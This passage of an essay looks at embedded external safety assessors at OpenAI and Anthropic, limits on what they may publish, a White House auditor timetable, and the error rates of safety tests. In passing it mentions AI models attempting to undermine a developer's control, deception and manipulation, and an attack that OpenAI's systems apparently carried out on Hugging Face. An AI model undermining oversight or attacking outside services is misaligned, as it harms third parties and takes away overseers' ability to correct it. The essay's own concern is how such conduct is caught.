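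OpenAI followed in November with four "embedded assessors", which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for attempts by AI models to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors. The team will study training, tests and internal use, and ask whether anyone could detect such an attempt from a model's reasoning.

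In a pilot, Transluce will examine OpenAI's own evaluations to find out how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This is close to what the earth scientists wanted, because it tests the evaluations themselves. But the pilot lasts only six weeks, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

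In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks talking to employees helps outsiders find their blind spots. Bredehoeft's surprises in hydrology likewise came from data nobody had thought to collect.

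OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily, but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's promise.

### What the assessors may publish

Anyone can download the data, code and results of the ShoreShop competition. Assessors embedded in an AI company work under much tighter rules. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can remove confidential information, as it did from the assessment of its research speed. METR had kept the right to disclose such redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

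Liam Byrne, the chair of a committee of the British Parliament, wrote to Anthropic in November about the missing material. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not supply it because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

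Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the management will see them. But Transluce may not publish any results about AI models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise inside a company before release.

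Secrecy also makes it harder to judge the assessors. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, points out that if assessors publish only an overall verdict, a company could choose a friendly one without anyone noticing. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

### Auditors by the end of December

In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

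The accord had no dates until a meeting in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the new dates. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

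On this timetable, companies may hire auditors a month before they have standards for the auditors to check. The standards will also be internal, and a good audit result will be only as useful as the standard used. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### Should a warning wait for field evidence?

Someone worried about AI could object that this testing takes time, and that a company might use the demand for field evidence as an excuse to ignore warnings. Navaie observes that nobody can ethically test a system to failure if failure would be catastrophic. Field evidence of the worst outcomes would therefore come too late.

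Some underground projects have stopped before any disaster, and others after one. At In Salah in Algeria, a carbon dioxide storage project suspended injection in 2011 because of an analysis of reservoir and seismic data. At Pohang in South Korea, a geothermal project was suspended after its injections had triggered a magnitude 5.5 earthquake. AI companies have also acted without complete evidence. Cotra notes that after the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety.

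The opposite objection is that weak tests give false comfort. Outside evaluators used to see an AI model mainly in its final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that tests at that stage could not have caught problems like the attack OpenAI's systems carried out on Hugging Face, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

Both objections depend on how often a test is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous. A good test and a weak test each wrongly flag 20% of the safe systems, but the good test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and the weak test flags 30%.

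| | Good test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems flagged, out of 50 | 45 | 15 |
| Safe systems flagged, out of 950 | 190 | 190 |
| Chance that a flagged system is dangerous | 19% | 7% |
| Chance that a cleared system is dangerous | 0.7% | 4.4% |

Before any test, each system has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Passing the weak test lowers the chance only to 4.4%, so a company that relaxes its other safeguards after a pass could easily end up less safe than if it hadn't tested.

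Even with the good test, about four warnings in five are false alarms. A company that waits for proof from the field will release 45 dangerous systems, while one that acts on every warning will delay 190 safe ones. Acting on the warnings is worthwhile if releasing one dangerous system does more harm than about four unnecessary delays. That is clearly true of a system that could help someone build a weapon, but it may not be true of one that writes rude emails.

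Nobody knows the real error rates of most safety tests, and the only way to learn them is to compare past warnings with what turned out to be true. Unlike the engineers at Pohang, who could not copy a geological fault, a company can keep a copy of the unfixed system and study it in isolation after acting on a warning. If it fixes the system straight away without keeping a copy, it may never learn whether the original was dangerous.
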